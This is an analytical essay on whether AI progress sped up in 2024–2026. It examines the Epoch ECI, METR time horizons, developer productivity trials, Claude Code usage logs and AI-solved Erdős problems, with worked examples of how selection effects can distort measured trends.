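The estimated break in the ECI comes before the first reasoning models. Its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. One explanation is that Epoch's first analysis required the two trend lines to meet. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump of nearly 5 points as well as faster growth, and two connected lines can fit a jump only if the second line starts rising before it.

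But non-reasoning models had sped up too. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record, set by Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points higher. Over the next year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Their average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

GPT-4 strongly influences this pattern because it was far ahead of other models when it came out. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was 121, non-reasoning models gained about 8.5 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, rather than just under 6. Progress since then would still be faster, but by a smaller margin.

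Epoch AI lists several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including longer computation before answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. The trend lines can't separate their effects. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also warns that its method for detecting acceleration assumes a single break in the trend, while real acceleration may be more continuous.

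### Does METR's method guarantee an exponential?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that exponential growth follows almost automatically from METR's method. Because METR's success curve uses the logarithm of task length, solving a few more tasks multiplies a model's time horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. As evidence, the post calculates time horizons from each model's overall score alone and gets much the same exponential trend.

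METR's tasks span about 13.3 doublings in length. If they were evenly spread over that range, each extra 7.5% of tasks solved would double a model's time horizon. A model that went from 70% to 75% would gain about two-thirds of a doubling, which looks much larger than a gain of 5 percentage points.

But the method doesn't determine when models make those gains. If scores had stopped rising in 2024, time horizons would have stopped rising too. One METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the growth is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and models' scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. The employee replaced the logistic curve with a different one and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each time horizon only from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with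 wider uncertainty.

On METR's original tasks, the yearly gain in average scores nearly doubled after October 2024, so the speed-up appears in the raw scores, before METR converts them into hours.

Whether progress is "twice as fast" still depends on the scale. Someone who thinks each ECI point above 130 represents half as much progress as a point below it could rescale the index so that the trend is almost a straight line. Hours of human work have a clearer meaning than index points, but doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily make the model twice as useful.

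The post's other criticism, that the sample is small, is stronger. Leading models in 2025 had time horizons between 1 and 4 hours, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the 1-to-2-hour tasks but none of the six 2-to-4-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The model's estimated time horizon was just under an hour.

The topics of METR's tasks are public, and the post points out that a developer could raise a model's time horizon considerably by training it on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. Developers might do this without trying to game the test, because they want models to have these skills anyway. The resulting progress would be real, but it would make general AI progress look faster than it was.

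### The case for a real speed-up

None of these explanations accounts for all of the speed-up in both series. The change of tasks doesn't affect the ECI or METR's original results, and selecting record-setting models doesn't explain why ordinary numbered releases show the same pattern. Any bias from choosing hard tasks should have faded by late 2025.

METR's 80% time horizons provide a check on the recent pace because they are much shorter than the 50% horizons, so the shortage of very long tasks affects them less. When METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, a commenter under *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon was on the existing trend, while its 50% horizon was far above it. Another commenter took this as a sign of noise in the 50% estimates.

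| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon doubled about every two months and the 80% time horizon every four and a half. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, both doubled about every two and a half months. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon. But the fast growth in early 2026 wasn't confined to estimates near the test's ceiling.

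Some of the late-2026 evidence comes from inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, originally built its forecasts around METR's time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added evidence on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up research, and shortened the forecasts only slightly. In November, the group shortened them sharply, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

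METR published an assessment of Anthropic in the same month. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled. METR could use private information, including results for unreleased models, so it may be able to detect a speed-up before it appears in public benchmarks, but outsiders can't fully check its estimate. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

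Including unreleased models can also bend a trend line. If a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, and an analyst adds internal models only at the end of the series, the line will gain three months of progress at once, or 3.5 points on the ECI's scale at a rate of 14 points a year. METR's benchmark figure is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer unreleased models, so it matters whether the earlier part of the trend includes such models too.

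Revenue provides evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd cautions that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth of total revenue speeds up as Anthropic's share rises.

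Suppose one company has revenue of 100 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 110 to 400, 1,900 and then 12,700. Its yearly growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth has sped up.

### How independent the evidence is

Epoch found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but the three findings are not fully independent. Epoch's own evaluations supply many of the results in the mathematics index and also supply scores for the ECI. METR's tasks are a more independent source, since METR builds and runs them itself. METR's assessment of Anthropic is less independent of the ECI, because its benchmark trend uses Anthropic's version of that index.

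All of the measures also test many of the same models, from the same few companies. Coding and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check automatically. If those companies concentrated on these subjects in 2024, every index that gives weight to them would have started rising faster at the same time. The agreement between the indices is therefore good evidence of faster progress on work that is easy to check, but much weaker evidence about other work.

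The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions, which may explain the lack of acceleration. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

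## Do studies of real-world use avoid these problems?

Studies of real-world use avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, but they have their own selection effects. Common kinds of evidence are trials that time people working with and without AI, companies' usage logs, and tallies of open mathematical problems that AI has solved. In each, people choose whether to take part, what to work on or which results to announce, and those choices change as AI improves.

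### Developers who won't work without AI

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

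A benchmark could not have shown this, because it records whether a model completes a task but not how long an expert spends writing prompts, waiting, and checking or correcting the result.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. The trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

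| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers probably gained more from AI than they had in the first trial. If the trials were independent and the reported ranges are 95% intervals, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But neither estimate from the second trial rules out AI having no effect, and only ten of the original 16 developers came back.

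The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial lost the developers whose speed-up may be largest. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

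Both choices make the estimated speed-up too small, and the bias grows as AI gets better. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and four of them suit AI particularly well. In the first year, the developer submits all ten. In the second year, AI has become so good at those four that the developer keeps them out of the trial.

| | Time saved on six ordinary tasks | Time saved on four tasks that suit AI | True average | Average in the trial |
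|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Year 2 | 12% | 60% | 31% | 12% |

AI's benefit more than doubles, but the trial shows it falling slightly. The selection effect here hides a real acceleration, whereas selection effects in incident counts and exploitation delays often make trends appear to accelerate when they do not.

Unfinished tasks probably add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to the group without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look quicker than it is. The abandoned tasks are right-censored, like the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its time-horizon ratings.

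Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective about what they submitted. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, so the time they saved may not match the value they gained.

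METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. It also says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* explores how large the bias might be. The overall speed-up in METR's data is about 6%. It rises to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, and the paper doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

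### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR considered several new study designs in February 2026. More developers might follow the rules if the pay were higher and the experiments were shorter and more intensive. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. Giving developers a fixed task would stop them from choosing what to submit.

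METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

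Nobody in METR's pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. For the same reason, the pilot can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It compares two models on a single task, and the ratio between them could be quite different for other work, such as designing an experiment. If METR repeated the task with each new model, it could build a trend line that doesn't depend on which tasks people submit, at least until the script became too fast to improve much further.

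Company records let researchers study AI without recruiting volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares how work changed at firms that had adopted the tools with how it changed over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose less, partly because code written with AI agents took longer to review and needed more revisions.

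A benchmark can't detect that bottleneck, because it ends when the code passes the tests. But firms chose when to adopt AI. If they tended to adopt it just as they were becoming more productive for other reasons, the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

### Longer turns in Claude Code

Usage logs record what people do with AI, including the many ordinary tasks that nobody would put in a benchmark. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in a single turn. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

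Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so this near-doubling describes a tiny share of use. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

Better models are one possible cause of the increase, but Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, and better models alone should have produced jumps when they were released. It suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. A better model can also shorten turns by doing the same work faster.

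The mix of users also affects the trend. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If many new users arrived and accounted for a larger share of sessions, the overall rate would fall even if each group's rate stayed the same.

| | Sessions by new users | Sessions by experienced users | Average rate of automatic approval |
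|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Month 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

The average falls by 5 percentage points even though neither group has changed its habits. If both groups had become more trusting, with rates of 22% and 42%, the average would still have fallen, to 27%. An analyst can remove this effect by applying the first month's mix, half new users and half experienced ones, to the second month's rates. That gives 32%, a rise of 2 points, which matches the change within each group.

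An extreme percentile can be even more sensitive to the mix of users. Suppose half of power users' turns last longer than 10 minutes, a quarter longer than 20, an eighth longer than 30, and so on, while everyone else's turns are shorter than 20 minutes.

| Power users' share of all turns | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 minutes |
| 0.8% | 30 minutes |
| 1.6% | 40 minutes |

The 99.9th percentile doubles when power users' share of turns rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, even though nobody gives the agent more freedom than before. The median would hardly change, because at least 98% of turns still come from everyone else.

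An influx of new users can also lower the 99.9th percentile. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks the new users may have contributed to this, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. In the example, doubling the number of turns without adding any power users would lower the percentile by 10 minutes.

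Following the same people over time would separate changes in their habits from changes in the mix of users. Anthropic's comparison of users by experience partly does this, but the people who reach 750 sessions are a selected group. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show how one person's habits change.

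The company could isolate the effect of a better model by randomly assigning similar users an old or a new model in the same week. The two groups would then have about the same experience and tasks on average, so any difference in turn length would come from the model.

Even a perfectly controlled log would measure the agent's running time, whereas a time horizon is measured in human working time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly 5 hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Interruptions also right-censor many turns, because the log can't show how long the agent could have continued. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

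Usage logs show how much freedom people give AI agents in practice, which benchmarks can't. They can also provide the measure of exposure that incident databases lack. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users allow them. If that is right, turns could become much longer without any improvement in the models.

### Solved problems without the failures

AI has solved open mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. One was a 1931 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how closely whole numbers can be packed if every subset of them must have a different sum. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, disproved it in 2026, and a computer checked the proof. A single success like this shows that AI can do something new, but not how often it succeeds or whether that rate is rising.

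In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned of a strong bias against reporting failures. People have little reason to announce that an AI model made no progress, and such news rarely spreads. Tao recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, and put the true success rate on Erdős problems at the time at one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that rate was still enough for about six to twelve solutions, mostly to easier problems. Even this log should be read with care, because it marks a problem as "solved" when a model claims to have solved it.

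A tally of problems solved by AI can grow quickly while the success rate stays the same. If AI solves 2% of the problems people give it, 500 attempts will produce about 10 solutions and 5,000 attempts about 100. The success rate can also fall while models improve, because the easiest problems are usually solved first.

OpenAI's announcements in 2026 show why the number of problems attempted matters. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release with statistics on the problems attempted. The model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%.

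Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A chart of that rate and the later one would show a sharp fall, although the later release was one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics. Success rates are comparable only if the problems are similarly hard. They also depend on how success is defined. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, about 6% of all those attempted, and many of the others as solved in special cases.

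Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that announcements also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power used, the help people gave, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Tao points to the First Proof project as a more controlled test. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts graded the answers from four AI systems. Seven problems received a passing solution from at least one system, so a single system may have solved fewer.

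### A list fixed in advance

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

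The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks solutions from any source. The number solved depends heavily on what counts as an attempt:

| What counts | Conjectures solved out of 68 |
|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 | 2 (3%) |
| Any attempt by GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's tests | 5 (7%) |
| Any solution by anyone, up to 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) |

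All 17 solutions are real progress, since every conjecture was open in August. But a chart rising from 2 to 17 in two months would reflect more attempts and more spending as well as better results. Reaching five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Many of the 17 were in OpenAI's October release, which came from a different model.

The rules prevented Adamczewski and Bloom from choosing the most flattering count afterwards. GPT-6 Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture during the main test, but they left that result out of the score because it cost $405. Repeated attempts also showed which successes depended on luck. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts each.

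With a complete log of attempts, researchers can calculate a success rate and a cost and compare models fairly, which they can't do with only a tally of successes. But the estimates are still imprecise when the sample is small. For two successes in 68 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a 2% chance of solving each conjecture would fail all 68 about a quarter of the time, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the older models had no chance.

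The list also provides little information about typical problems, because Bloom chose the conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting among those still open, after people had already tried AI on many Erdős problems. So the 3% is not evidence of slow progress since January, when Tao estimated one or two percent for Erdős problems in general.

A fixed list keeps unsolved problems in the data as right-censored cases. On 29 October, 51 of the 68 conjectures were still open. As with benchmark lifetimes, researchers would need to follow similar lists for the same length of time to compare years fairly. A rise in the share of problems solved would be better evidence of acceleration than a rise in the number solved, although the share would still depend on how many people tried and how much they spent.

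Later models may learn published solutions during training. Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing the conjectures solved before a new model's training cutoff, then comparing all models on the rest. This would remove both conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved, so its score would fall to zero if the comparison used its original results. A later model that was no better could then solve one conjecture and appear to have made a breakthrough. Giving GPT-6 Astra a new attempt at the remaining conjectures would make the comparison fairer.
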